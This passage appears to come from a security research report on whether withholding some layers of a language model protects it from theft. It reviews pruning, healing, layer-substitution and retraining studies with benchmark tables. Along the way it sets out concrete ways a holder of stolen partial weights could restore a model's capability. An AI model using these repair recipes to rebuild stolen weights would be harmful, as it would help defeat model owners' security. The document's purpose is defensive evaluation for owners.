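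Healing settings can also decide the outcome. Gromov and colleagues first gave every model adapters of rank 64, where the rank sets how many weights the adapters have. When this left a model much worse than no healing, they tried lower ranks and kept the one with the best MMLU score. They chose rank 8 for Llama-2-70B, 4 for Mistral-7B and 2 for Llama-2-7B. Rank mattered more when they removed the deepest layers than when they chose the block by similarity. In Mistral-7B, lower ranks improved MMLU but worsened the loss on web text, which suggests that the larger adapters were overfitting to that text.

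A holder can search for good settings in the same way, since MMLU is public. An owner who heals once with default settings may therefore underestimate what the holder could achieve, and should vary the rank, the learning rate and the amount of text. Repeating runs with different random seeds is less useful, since it made no meaningful difference when Gromov and colleagues tried it with Llama-2-13B.

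### Why the thresholds don't apply to every set of layers

The Llama-2 thresholds apply to the most favourable block of layers that Gromov and colleagues could find, so they don't show that a thief can skip an arbitrary half of a model's layers. There are about 10.5 million ways to choose eight layers from 32, and most of them include layers that a pruning researcher would never remove.

Skipping an early layer changes the input of every layer after it, so the error can grow through the rest of the network. Gromov and colleagues found that removing shallow layers or random layers from Llama-2-7B gave clearly lower MMLU scores than removing the layers chosen by their similarity-based method.

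Instead of relying on uncertain scoring rules, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, divided four models into pairs of neighbouring layers and tested removing every set of up to six pairs, or up to four in the largest model. This produced about 53,000 pruned models. They call a pair critical if removing it alone more than doubles perplexity. Llama-3.1-8B had three critical pairs out of 16, Qwen3-14B had three out of 20, Gemma-3-4B had five out of 17 and Qwen3-1.7B had four out of 14. The critical pairs were usually the first ones in the model, and the best set to remove never included any of them.

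Random removal probably does badly partly because four pairs chosen at random from Llama-3.1-8B would include at least one critical pair 61% of the time.

Because the search was exhaustive, it also shows the minimum damage from skipping layers before any repair. The table gives perplexity on encyclopedia text after removing the best set of pairs.

| Model | Layers | Intact | Best 8 layers removed | Best 12 layers removed |
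| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 26.5 | 73.4 | 229.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 32.0 | 46.7 | 93.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13.7 | 33.6 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 15.0 | 23.1 | not tested |

Removing any four pairs of layers from Llama-3.1-8B raises its perplexity to at least about 2.5 times the original value. The search covered only whole pairs, so removing eight individually chosen layers might raise perplexity slightly less. These figures are most useful to an owner when whoever holds the stolen part of the model can't do any training, which is unusual.

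Su and colleagues also found that healing can change which gaps do the least harm. Outside the critical pairs, removing two neighbouring pairs did more damage than removing each alone did in total, and this effect faded over a distance of three to six layers. Without healing, it was therefore best to split four or more removed pairs into two or three separate runs. Removing the best single block instead gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher. When they healed each gap with a simple linear map, it was best to remove one block, or one block and a short second run.

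That map was fitted to the intact model's internal vectors, which most holders don't have, so the result may not carry over to ordinary healing. But it is consistent with the experiment on the deepest layers, where a block that looked like a poor choice before healing turned out nearly as good as the informed choice. An owner comparing several splits should rank them by their scores after repair.

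The pruning results also don't show that half of a model's layers are useless to a thief, because retraining might make them useful. The reported thresholds come from training small adapters on a few hundred million tokens, and a determined thief could train much more. Without that extra training, the thief is unlikely to do better by having a different set of layers. If Llama-2 falls to chance without its most dispensable 55% of layers, it should do no better without some other 55%, assuming the similarity measure found something close to the best block to remove.

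Yuan and colleagues show some of the difference that heavier repair makes. They removed 24 of the 48 layers of Qwen2.5-14B. When they chose the layers by Block Influence and did no healing, the MMLU score fell from 79.8 to 24.6, which is chance level. When they chose the layers by their own method and trained the reduced model on half a billion tokens using the intact model's outputs, it scored 36.5. The model was still badly damaged, but the improvement shows that the point of collapse depends on the repair as well as the model. An owner should therefore measure the healed score at several training budgets and check whether it is still rising at the largest one.

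### Newer and larger models

Gromov and colleagues' models date from 2023, and more recent ones seem to degrade more when layers are skipped without healing. In *Output-Aware Block Influence*, Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues (2026) removed eight layers from each of three newer models and tested them on 18 tasks without retraining. They compared Block Influence with scores that use a Jacobian lens, a linear map that estimates how a change at one layer affects the final residual stream. Like Block Influence, their best variants measure the angle between a layer's input and output vectors, but after carrying both vectors forward to the model's output.

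Even the best of these choices did a lot of damage. Llama-3.1-8B's average score fell from 55.7 to 37.9, and Qwen3-8B's from 58.1 to 44.7. The worst choices left models with perplexities in the tens of thousands, yet these still scored 25.0 for Llama and 29.1 for Qwen. With the best choices, Llama kept about two-fifths of its original lead over those scores, and Qwen a little over half. Gemma-3-12B's score fell less, from 60.0 to 50.7, but the eight layers were only a sixth of its total.

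Small changes in which layers were removed made a large difference to perplexity. In Llama-3.1-8B, Block Influence and the best new score agreed on six of the eight layers to remove, but perplexity was 4,204 with one choice and 36 with the other. Gemma-3-12B had a sensitive group in the middle, roughly layers 20 to 28, where removing a single layer multiplied perplexity by up to 20. Block Influence still selected layers from this group for removal. Gemma's next-token predictions also first become readable in these layers, so the small changes they make to the direction of the hidden state seem to be important.

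*Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* includes a more unusual design, Qwen3.8-27B, in which three of every four layers use a form of attention that needs less compute. A similarity rule that normally selects a deep block selected this model's first layers instead. Even after repair with a linear map, removing those layers gave more than twice the perplexity of removing the set that Su and colleagues found by testing candidates directly. An owner therefore can't assume that similarity scores will mark the deep layers of a new architecture as redundant, or that the marked layers are dispensable.

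Newer models look much more robust after healing. Lu and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, tuned the two layers at the cut, and kept 97% of the MMLU score and 90% of the average over seven tests. For Llama-3-70B, they report 95% retention with a fifth of the model removed and 91% with 30% removed. Their comparison with other methods on the 70-billion-parameter model is unreliable because all five rows for rival methods repeat the scores listed for the 8-billion-parameter model, and one of those rows is their own method's result under a different name. Their own figures for the larger model don't have this problem, but they deserve some caution until someone repeats the experiment.

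Yuan and colleagues ran the largest tests, on Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which the feed-forward part of most layers consists of many separate networks and each token uses only a few of them. The scores below are averages over seven demanding tests, mostly of mathematics, science and programming. The Block Influence column gives the results when they chose the layers by that simpler score and healed the model in the same general way.

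| Model | Removed | Intact | Searched choice, healed | Block Influence, healed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 1/8 of layers | 78.5 | 75.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1/4 of layers | 78.5 | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 layers | 80.1 | 78.9 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 layers | 80.1 | 74.3 | 74.0 |

Qwen3-32B lost less than 6 points without a quarter of its layers, which is surprising because earlier measurements had suggested that it uses all of them. The 16 layers missing from DeepSeek-R1 held 162 billion of its 671 billion parameters. The owner of a mixture-of-experts model can therefore withhold a large share of the weights and still leave a thief with a good model, if those weights are in layers the model can do without.

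The careful search for layers added only 0.3 to 1.8 points over Block Influence, so most of the recovery must have come from the healing or from the models' tolerance for missing layers. That agrees with the Llama-2-70B experiment, in which healing nearly erased the advantage of an informed choice of layers. But both methods avoided bad positions, so the small difference doesn't mean that any 16 layers would have worked as well.

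A thief would probably do worse than these figures suggest. Yuan and colleagues trained the shortened models to match the intact model's probabilities on half a billion tokens of text. For these two models, the text was a public collection of worked reasoning. A thief can download the text but may not have access to the probabilities. In a comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, training on text alone gave substantially worse results, and with an eighth of the layers removed, longer training made the model's behaviour less like the original's.

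Losses on some tasks are also larger than the averages. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing middle or deep layers from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B sharply reduces performance on school-level maths.

None of these studies tested a current frontier model, open or closed. DeepSeek-R1 is the nearest in size, but it dates from early 2025, and Yuan and colleagues selected the 8 or 16 layers to remove from it because removing them did little harm. The owner of a newer model has to test that model with the exact layers they intend to withhold.

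## Putting substitutes in place of the missing layers

If skipping the missing layers gives a poor model, the holder can fill the gap instead. If layers 11 to 14 are missing, for example, the holder can run layers 7 to 10 a second time or repeat layer 10 four times. They can also average the weights of a layer below the gap with those of a layer above it, or insert new layers with random weights and train them. An owner should test all of these substitutes, as well as simply skipping the layers, both before and after training.

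### When a substitute is better than an empty gap

Suppose the missing layers would have added a vector f to the residual stream, and the substitute adds g. Skipping leaves the stream wrong by f, while the substitute leaves it wrong by f − g. Before any training, the substitute brings the stream closer to its correct value only if

g · f > ½‖g‖²

If f and g are equally long, the angle between them has to be less than 60 degrees.

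Layers with random weights fail this test. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are almost at right angles, so the error has a length of about √(‖f‖² + ‖g‖²). If f and g are equally long, that is 41% more than the error from skipping. The stream still lacks what the missing layers would have added, and it also contains noise. The noise probably does most harm in an early gap, where the stream vector is still short.

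Scaling down a substitute's output can reduce the harm it does. If g is as long as f but 75 degrees away from it, adding g makes the error 22% larger than skipping the layer does, while adding a quarter of g makes it 3% smaller. The holder can't calculate the right strength without knowing f, but they can start at zero and let training find it. A new layer whose output matrices are all zero adds nothing, so the model starts where skipping left it. The layer's other weights must not all be zero too, or it would never learn. An owner who tests only ordinary random layers is therefore assuming a worse starting point than the holder could choose.

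### Repeating and reordering the layers of a finished model

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tested copied layers as substitutes in trained models, without retraining. They worked mainly with the 32-layer Llama2-7B and five tests, including science questions, maths word problems and predicting a missing word. They rescaled each score so that guessing counts as 0 and the intact model as 1. They altered progressively longer runs of layers in the middle of the model.

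Skipping the run of layers made performance decline gradually. Replacing every layer in the run with a copy of the centre layer soon reduced performance to the level of guessing, by far the worst result of all the changes tested. A holder would probably do even worse, because they don't have the gap's centre layer and would have to copy one from the edge.

To find out why copies do so much damage, they compared the model's internal vectors when five middle layers were skipped and when copies replaced those layers. With the layers skipped, the pattern of similarity between vectors at different depths stayed close to that of the intact model. With copies, the vectors drifted further apart at each repetition, and the last layers behaved abnormally. This makes sense if each copy adds roughly the same vector, because additions in one direction move the internal vector much further than additions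 in unrelated directions.

The middle layers aren't interchangeable, even though the model still works without some of them. Sun, Pickett and colleagues conclude that these layers represent information in the same way but do different things with it.

Reversing the middle layers, shuffling them, or running them side by side and averaging their outputs all did less damage than skipping them. This doesn't help a holder who lacks the layers, but it does mean that an owner shouldn't count on a thief being unable to assemble unlabelled layers. A shuffled model still partly works, so the thief can improve the order by trial and error. Most of the changes did the most harm to maths and abstract reasoning. Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, tolerated reordering less well than Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B.

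The first and last layers differ from the middle ones. In Llama2-13B, the vectors fell into four groups by depth: the first layer, the next three, a long middle section, and the last one or two. A layer copied from one group is presumably a poor substitute for a layer in another, so if the owner withholds the first or last layers, the holder has few suitable layers to copy.

### Replacing a lost stage during training

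A training run can lose layers without any theft. If it uses rented machines, all the machines holding a particular stage (a block of consecutive layers) may disappear at once, along with the stage's weights. Developers usually prepare for this by saving copies of the whole model, or by having each machine also store and compute the next stage. *All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) proposes a method called CheckFree that uses neither precaution. It builds a replacement for the lost stage from the two neighbouring stages, and training continues.

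They first compared four replacements in a model with 500 million parameters and 24 layers, divided into six stages. The model trained on web pages, with a 16% chance of a stage failure each hour. Copying the previous stage worked much better than starting from random weights, and averaging the two neighbours worked much better than copying. The best results came from an average that gives more weight to the neighbour with the larger gradient:

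W(i) = [ω(i−1) · W(i−1) + ω(i+1) · W(i+1)] / [ω(i−1) + ω(i+1)]

W(i) stands for the weights of stage i, and ω for the squared length of a stage's most recent gradient, the vector that training uses to update its weights. If the neighbours' gradients have lengths 2 and 1, each weight in the new stage is 80% of the first neighbour's corresponding weight plus 20% of the second's. The idea is that a stage with a large gradient still needs more training, and the new stage can take over some of its work. CheckFree also raises the new stage's learning rate by 10%.

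If the stages are equal, each has four layers, so each lost layer is replaced with a blend of the layers four places below and four places above it. Someone holding a partly stolen model with a similar gap can fill it the same way. They don't have the gradients from the original run, but the plain average, which came second, can be computed without them.

The comparison doesn't include skipping the missing layers, so it doesn't show that any of the four replacements is better than leaving them out. It also measures how quickly a run recovers as training continues after each failure, so a replacement could do well even if the model was useless in the minutes after the repair.

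The amount of extra training gives a better idea of how much harm losing a stage does. The table shows how many training steps the 500-million-parameter model needed to reach a fixed loss, calculated from the reported training hours and the time per step. A run that never loses a stage needs about 10,000 steps. CheckFree+ extends CheckFree so that it can also replace the first and last stages.

| Chance of a stage failure per hour | Return to a saved copy | CheckFree | CheckFree+ |
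| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 22,000 | 14,500 | 14,000 |
| 10% | 24,500 | 16,000 | 14,500 |
| 16% | 24,800 | 22,000 | 18,000 |

At the lowest failure rate, the CheckFree run lasted 368 hours, long enough for about 18 failures. It needed 4,500 extra steps, or about 250 per failure (2.5% of an undisturbed run). If the 5% failure rate applies to each stage separately, there were more failures and each added fewer steps. In Martic and colleagues' terms, the 2.5% figure would put the hardness of replacing a middle stage at roughly 0.02. This is very low, and it probably understates how much training a finished model would need after the same repair. Many of the failures came early, when the lost stage had learned little, and the run still had its original training data.

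Whether CheckFree saves time depends on the failure rate. Storing and computing each stage twice loses no progress but makes every step slower. That method took 420 hours at all three failure rates, while CheckFree took 368 hours at the lowest and 563 at the highest.

The pattern was similar in a smaller model with 124 million parameters and a larger one with 1.5 billion. Blagoev and colleagues trained the larger model for 30,000 steps with a 16% chance of failure per hour, then measured its perplexity on four kinds of text.

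| Text | No failures | CheckFree | CheckFree+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 16.07 | 17.59 | 17.07 |
| Books | 13.32 | 14.58 | 13.46 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 19.85 | 21.36 | 20.86 |
| Scientific papers | 12.25 | 13.33 | 12.46 |

Perplexity was 8–9% higher with CheckFree and 1–6% higher with CheckFree+. Blagoev and colleagues suggest that the method may work better on larger models because they tend to have more redundancy. The experiment is only weak evidence for this, since the largest model is tiny by current standards and its run stopped before converging.

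The first and last stages have only one neighbour each, so there is nothing to average. Simply copying that neighbour significantly reduced performance. To prepare for such a loss, CheckFree+ swaps the order of the first two stages, and of the last two, for half of the training data. The second stage learns to perform the first stage's function, and the second-to-last learns to perform the last stage's, so a copy of either can replace its lost neighbour. The embedding table and the output matrix cannot be replaced this way, so neighbouring machines keep exact copies of them. The swapping slows training slightly when nothing fails.

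A holder can't add this preparation after the theft, because the neighbour has to be trained while the other stage is still available. But an owner who trains this way to survive machine failures also makes the first and last stages much easier to replace, and so less useful to withhold. This is a problem for Long's proposed network of strangers, which needs to survive the loss of machines and prevent anyone from rebuilding the model from a few stages.

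Neither version of CheckFree can recover two neighbouring stages that fail together. A holder could instead take layers from further away, but the study doesn't show how well this would work.

### Averaging the weights of a finished model

In their mathematical analysis, Blagoev and colleagues also find that the slowdown in training after a failure depends on the squared difference between what the lost layer would have added to the stream and a weighted average of what its neighbours add. This difference is the error f − g from before. However, the proof assumes a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, and a neural network's loss isn't convex. The proof also averages the neighbours' outputs, while CheckFree averages their weights.

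Different substitutes for a missing layer can give very different results. The feed-forward part of a layer has thousands of internal units in arbitrary order. Unit 500 in one layer may have nothing to do with unit 500 in the next, so averaging the two layers' weights blends unrelated units.

Wang, Shen and colleagues show the effect in a finished model in *Layer as Puzzle Pieces*. They cut Llama-2-7B to 23 layers, then blended layers 19 and 20 into one in various proportions. Every blend had higher perplexity than keeping layer 20 alone, even when they blended only the attention parts or only the feed-forward parts. They didn't retrain the blends, so training might have fixed the problem, as it seems to in CheckFree. Repeated failures may even help CheckFree, because a stage built from its neighbours starts with its units in a similar order to theirs, which should make the next average less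 destructive.

A holder can avoid the problem by running both neighbours and averaging their outputs. This doubles the computation for each missing layer, which is practical if only a few are missing. It may still not work better than leaving the layer out, because the averaged output also has to point roughly in the right direction.

### Training a copy that starts weak

The best evidence on filling gaps with copied layers and then training the model comes from *FlexiGPT* (Smith, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a method for fitting models onto phones. *FlexiGPT* removed 30% of Llama-2-7B, choosing the layers by Block Influence. It filled each gap with the weights of a similar remaining layer, usually one close by, and added a small low-rank adapter that starts as an approximation of the difference between the missing weights and the copied ones. It also scaled the filled-in layers' outputs down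 to a small size at the start, then trained the model on a billion tokens. The intact model's perplexity was 5.11.

| Gap filled with | Perplexity before training | Perplexity after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 22.8 | 6.71 |
| Corrected copy, weak at first | 21.8 | 6.55 |
| Corrected copy, full strength | 8,649 | 6.68 |
| Copy with an ordinary adapter, weak at first | 19.7 | 6.63 |

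At full strength, the copies ruined the model, even though their correction came from the missing weights. Training on a billion tokens repaired nearly all the damage, and the model ended up slightly better than the one whose gap was left empty. Smith and colleagues say that perplexity before training generally indicates which method will do better after it, but their own results don't support this very well. An owner who sees a perplexity in the thousands before training shouldn't conclude that the substitute has failed.

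The last row is the most relevant to theft because it leaves out the correction that requires the missing weights. Leaving it out raised the final perplexity only from 6.55 to 6.63. Smith and colleagues also used the missing weights to choose which layer to copy, but their rule tended to pick nearby layers, so someone with a partly stolen model could copy the nearest layer and probably lose little. The method therefore needs almost no change to work on a stolen model.

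Filling the gap with copies gains little over ordinary healing, though. On five tests of science and common sense, the model with copies averaged 62.3 and the healed model with an empty gap averaged 61.6. (These averages are calculated from the individual scores because the printed averages don't match them.) With 40% of the model removed, the averages were 58.4 and 57.4, and the difference in perplexity more than doubled, from 0.16 to 0.34. Filling the gap may matter more as the gap grows, so an owner who plans to withhold many layers has more reason to test substitutes.

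The experiment stops at a billion tokens, and much of the training went into small adapters. New or copied layers that are fully trainable have more capacity to learn than an empty gap. We don't know whether their advantage would grow with ten or a hundred times more training, and the owner of a valuable model should try to find out on a smaller model of the same design.

### Repairs that need information the holder lacks

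Some pruning methods merge the layers they remove into those that remain. In *LaCo*, Yang, Cao and Zhao (2024) combine layer l with the m layers after it:

θ*(l) = θ(l) + [θ(l+1) − θ(l)] + … + [θ(l+m) − θ(l)]

Here θ(l) stands for all the weights of layer l. The formula uses the weights of every layer removed, which a holder doesn't have. After each merge, the method runs about ten sentences through the shortened model and the intact one, and keeps the merge only if their final vectors are similar enough. A holder can't run this check unless they can see the intact model's final vectors.

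Merging layers adds little over deleting them. With about a quarter of the parameters removed, Yang and colleagues report that their merging method, LaCo, retained 80% of performance for Llama2-7B, 85% for Llama2-13B and 73% for Baichuan2-7B. Men and colleagues retained 86%, 92% and 85% on a similar set of tests by deletion alone. LaCo did much better on summaries, where the pruned Llama2-7B scored 15.64, against 0.67 after Men and colleagues' deletions. But this was probably due to which layers LaCo removes, because Wang and colleagues repeated it on Llama2-7B without the merging and got slightly better results. The average score rose from 44.7 to 45.1, and perplexity on encyclopedia text fell from 42.7 to 21.2.

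Wang and colleagues designed a merge that does help. It joins the most important units from each of two layers into a new layer of the usual size, instead of averaging the layers. This raised the average score by about 2 points, and further training to match the intact model's internal vectors raised it by another 4. The merge requires the removed weights and the training requires the intact model's vectors, and most holders have neither.

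Another repair corrects the magnitude of the residual stream. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *PRUNE&COMP* that every layer in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B increases this magnitude, one early layer by more than 70%. When a layer is missing, the stream reaches the next one with too small a magnitude, and the additions of later layers count for too much. Their method measures the average ratio α of the missing layer's output magnitude to its input magnitude, and multiplies the stream by α at the gap. It can build this factor into the embedding table and the output matrices of the earlier layers, so the finished model needs no extra computation.

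The full method removes one layer at a time and corrects the scale before choosing the next layer to remove. With five layers of Llama-3-8B removed by Block Influence, this lowered the average perplexity on three text collections from 28.7 to 14.6. Some of the gain comes from choosing different layers, which the holder of a partly stolen model can't do.

Measuring α also requires the missing layer, but the correction is a single number, so the holder can try values from 1 to 2 in small steps and keep the one with the lowest loss on ordinary text. If four missing layers each made the stream 5% larger, the right factor would be about 1.05⁴, or 1.22. The search takes a few minutes and no training, so an owner should run it too before recording the score for an empty gap.

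## Choosing the tasks that decide whether a partial copy works

Whether a damaged model looks worth stealing can depend on the test. Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, deleted half of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and retrained the rest heavily. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the 16-layer model scored 58.7, compared with 51.3 for Gemma 2 2B, a free model with little more than half as many parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, the 16-layer model scored only 16.8, compared with 23.9 for Gemma. An owner who judged the copy against the free model would have reached opposite conclusions about its worth, depending on which test they ran.

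### Picking an answer and writing one

Most tests in pruning research are multiple-choice, like MMLU. They only check whether the model gives the right option the highest probability, so it doesn't have to write anything.

To solve a GSM8K problem, the model has to write out several lines of working, and each line depends on the ones before it. Suppose a solution has n steps, and the model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of a correct answer is pⁿ. If missing layers lower p from 99% to 95%, accuracy on one-step problems drops by only 4 points. On 20-step problems it drops from 82% to 36%, and on 100-step problems from 37% to less than 1%. Real models sometimes correct their own mistakes, so their accuracy probably falls less than this, unless the missing layers were also needed for checking.

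*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* compares the two kinds of test on the same MMLU questions, with one layer at a time deleted from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. When the evaluation program ranked the options by probability, only deleting the earliest layers lowered the score much. When the models had to write until they reached an answer, deleting middle and deep layers also lowered it substantially. On MathQA, a maths test that lists the possible answers, deleting any one layer lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by about 6 points at most. On GSM8K, where the model had to write out its reasoning to solve maths problems, the worst deletions lowered its score by 60 points or more.

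Gromov and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B's scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell as soon as they removed any layers, but its MMLU score stayed fairly flat, even when the model wrote out its reasoning first. They take this as early evidence that deep layers matter for difficult computations and not for long answers as such. The MMLU part of that evidence is rather weak, because the intact model already handled the written-reasoning format badly, scoring only about 43% with it against 69% without it.

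HellaSwag is an exception to the simple split between picking an answer and writing one. The model only has to pick the most plausible ending for a short passage, yet its score fell immediately when a block of layers was removed. When single layers were deleted from Llama-3.1-8B, only the early layers mattered for HellaSwag. Both results can be true, because removing a block can do damage that deleting any one layer does not. An owner therefore can't assume that scores on every multiple-choice test will hold up as well as MMLU scores when layers are missing.

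### Eleven tests after the same repair

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful comparison in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, because they repaired each model before testing both kinds of ability. They removed a quarter of the layers from four open models, then trained small adapters on a single graphics processor to repair them. Seven of their tests had fixed answers. The other four required writing: GSM8K, XSum summaries, and two sets of Python tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which are scored by running the code.

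One version of the repair used about 90,000 public instructions with their published answers, and another used the same instructions with answers written by the intact model. The table gives retention for models that lost the layers with the lowest Block Influence.

| Model | Fixed-answer tests, intact model's answers | Writing tests, intact model's answers | GSM8K, intact model's answers | GSM8K, public answers |
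| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-2B | 85.9% | 45.5% | 25.9% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3% | 63.4% | 75.8% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5% | 46.8% | 32.9% | 27.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1% | 42.1% | 39.5% | 23.6% |

Llama kept an average of 63.4% of its performance, but the four results varied considerably. It kept about three-quarters on GSM8K and on summaries, 63% on HumanEval+ and only 39% on MBPP+, where it had to write code from a plain-language description.

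As before, guessing inflates the retention figures on fixed-answer tests. On OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, the repaired Llama scored 26.0%, about what guessing would give, which still counts as 77% retention. If a guessing-level score counts as zero, Llama's retention over the seven tests is about 84% (calculated from the individual scores), and the gap between picking answers and writing them shrinks from 27 points to about 20.

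Removing layers can affect scores on some writing tests much more than others. When Shrestha and colleagues removed two layers from the end of Llama, the repaired model kept 87% of its score on GSM8K, a maths test, but only 4% of its score on XSum, a test of one-sentence summaries. This may be because the model kept writing after it should have stopped, which would ruin a one-sentence summary but not a maths answer.

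They also tried a repair aimed at GSM8K. They had each intact model write eight solutions to every problem in the GSM8K training set, about 60,000 in total, and trained all the weights of the damaged model on most of them. The repaired models still scored well below the intact ones. Llama rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, against 79.3% for the intact model. Qwen rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, against 89.4%, and Mistral reached only 11.3%, against 46.1%.

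However, the general repair in the table, which used small adapters and mixed instructions, brought the same damaged Llama to 60.1%, compared with 51.5% after the targeted repair. Mistral also did better with the general repair, at 18.2%. The targeted training covered only about 7,500 different problems, so the models may have overfitted to them. An owner who tried only the targeted repair would have underestimated what a holder could do.

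Reinforcement learning on GSM8K after the general repair helped further. Mistral reached 28.5%, or about 61% of its intact score, before longer training made it much worse. Qwen's retention rose from 33% to 42%.

### Wrong sums and unmatched brackets

Part of the damage is to basic arithmetic. In one example from Shrestha and colleagues, a pruned model had to work out how many eggs 32 chickens lay in a week if each lays six a day. It set the problem up correctly but calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192. It then multiplied 364 by 7, also incorrectly, and answered 2,448.

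A test of 200 questions such as (7 + 5) − 6, each with a single-digit answer, measured arithmetic without requiring a long solution. The model gets a question right if the correct digit is its most likely next token. Deleting one layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score substantially, even though errors could not build up over several lines. Most of the layers that mattered for this test were also ones whose deletion lowered the model's GSM8K score.

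Code has an equivalent weakness. Deleting layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B sharply increased the number of unbalanced brackets. One pruned model wrote a program with a sensible method, but it couldn't run because a square bracket was closed with a round one. Other layers barely mattered, including some early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama. The location of the sensitive layers varied between models.

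Pruned models also tend to repeat themselves, but this doesn't explain the failures. Qwen and Llama still wrote largely fluent text after losing layers in the region where deletions hurt maths and code most. Deleting layer 24 from Mistral made it ramble after it had finished a valid answer, without a matching drop in its scores. Reading a few samples is therefore a poor way to judge a partial copy.

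Shrestha and colleagues use the single-layer deletions to find possible faults and don't claim that these deletions predict the effect of removing several layers. But the same faults appeared in the models that had lost a quarter of their layers. Accuracy on the single-digit questions fell to an average of 29% across three model families, and repair restored only part of the lost accuracy. Llama did best, with about 50% after repair compared with 60% when intact. The repaired models also still wrote code with unbalanced brackets and undefined variables.

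### Half the layers gone and 94 billion tokens of retraining

Someone who has stolen a valuable model may use far more computing power to repair it than one graphics processor can provide. Minitron, the 16-layer Llama from the start of this section, is the best available test of a large repair. Sreenivas and colleagues trained it on 94 billion tokens to match the intact model's output probabilities. For comparison, they made a second model with the same number of parameters by keeping all 32 layers and narrowing them. They later trained both models further on maths, code and instructions, followed by two rounds of preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers.

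| Test | Intact | 32 narrower layers | 16 full-width layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 65.3 | 60.5 | 58.7 |
| GSM8K | 48.6 | 41.2 | 16.8 |
| MMLU, after further training | 69.4 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| GSM8K, after further training | 83.8 | 79.8 | 71.1 |
| HumanEval, after further training | 72.6 | 47.0 | 42.7 |

The first two rows suggest that maths performance depends more on depth than on the number of parameters. The two smaller models had the same number of parameters and the same amount of retraining, and they scored similarly on MMLU. On GSM8K, however, the narrower model kept 85% of the intact model's score, while the shallower one kept 35%.

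Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned the released 16-layer model from before the further training on answers generated by the intact model. It scored 23.9% on GSM8K (49.2% retention) and 15.3% on MBPP+ (34.3% retention). It still scored far below the intact model's 58% on single-digit arithmetic. They treat Minitron only as suggestive evidence, because the share of layers removed, the choice of layers and the training all differ from those in their own experiments.

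The last three rows of the table weaken the case that the damage is permanent. After the further training, the 16-layer model scored 71.1 on GSM8K, 85% of the intact model's score. This reverses the comparison that opened this section, since the free Gemma 2 2B scored 52.2 after its own instruction training. Performance on code recovered less, to 59% of the intact model's score.

Someone with only a partial copy would struggle to repeat this recipe without access to the intact model, because Minitron was trained on that model's probabilities for all 94 billion tokens. An earlier study, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), recommends retraining on such probabilities alone, unless many layers have been removed, in which case it recommends also using the intact model's internal vectors. Sreenivas and colleagues also found that this kind of training worked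 better than ordinary training on text.

The best choice of layers to remove can also depend on the test. In one study, removing scattered layers could give a lower next-token loss than removing a single block. But when the 16 layers that seemed least important individually were removed, the model scored 50% on Winogrande, no better than guessing on this two-option test of common sense. Removing layers 16 to 31 as a block gave 59.5%.

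### When the model gets more time to think

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they usually do better on hard problems when the chain is longer. Researchers call this improvement test-time scaling. It is a demanding test of a partial copy because the chain can run to thousands of tokens.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed one to three layers from Qwen3-8B and one or two from s1.1-7B, a smaller reasoning model. They chose the layers with three pruning methods and let the models reason for 512 to 8,192 tokens. One of their tests was AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for school students.

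With one layer missing, Qwen3-8B's AIME24 score, averaged over the three pruning methods, rose from about 35% at the shortest reasoning limit to 45% at the longest. With two layers missing, it rose only from about 8% to 15%. The same model's MMLU score declined only gradually as it lost layers. The smaller model was more fragile, and with two layers missing its scores stayed flat or fell with longer reasoning.

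GSM8K would probably not have shown most of this damage. In Shrestha and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B without two layers kept 93% of its GSM8K score after repair. The models and repairs differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports the same pattern within a single model. Pruning lowered that model's score by 1.9 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on the harder MATH-500, and 14.0 on AIME.

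Many of the damaged models got stuck in loops. Wang, Lyu and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least ten times. When they chose which layers to remove by Block Influence, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that looped rose from 10% to 40% with one layer missing and to 100% with two. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the loops but didn't restore the reasoning. On one AIME problem, the damaged s1.1-7B correctly reached the required prime, 17, then repeated one sentence about it until it reached its length limit. After fine-tuning, it wrote a tidy solution based on the wrong prime, 11, and gave the wrong answer.

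Simple fixes were not enough to restore the model's performance. Changing how randomly the model picks its next token gave little benefit, and penalising repeated words usually made results worse. Letting the model try a problem up to 32 times helped, but a model missing two or more layers still solved far fewer problems than the intact model.

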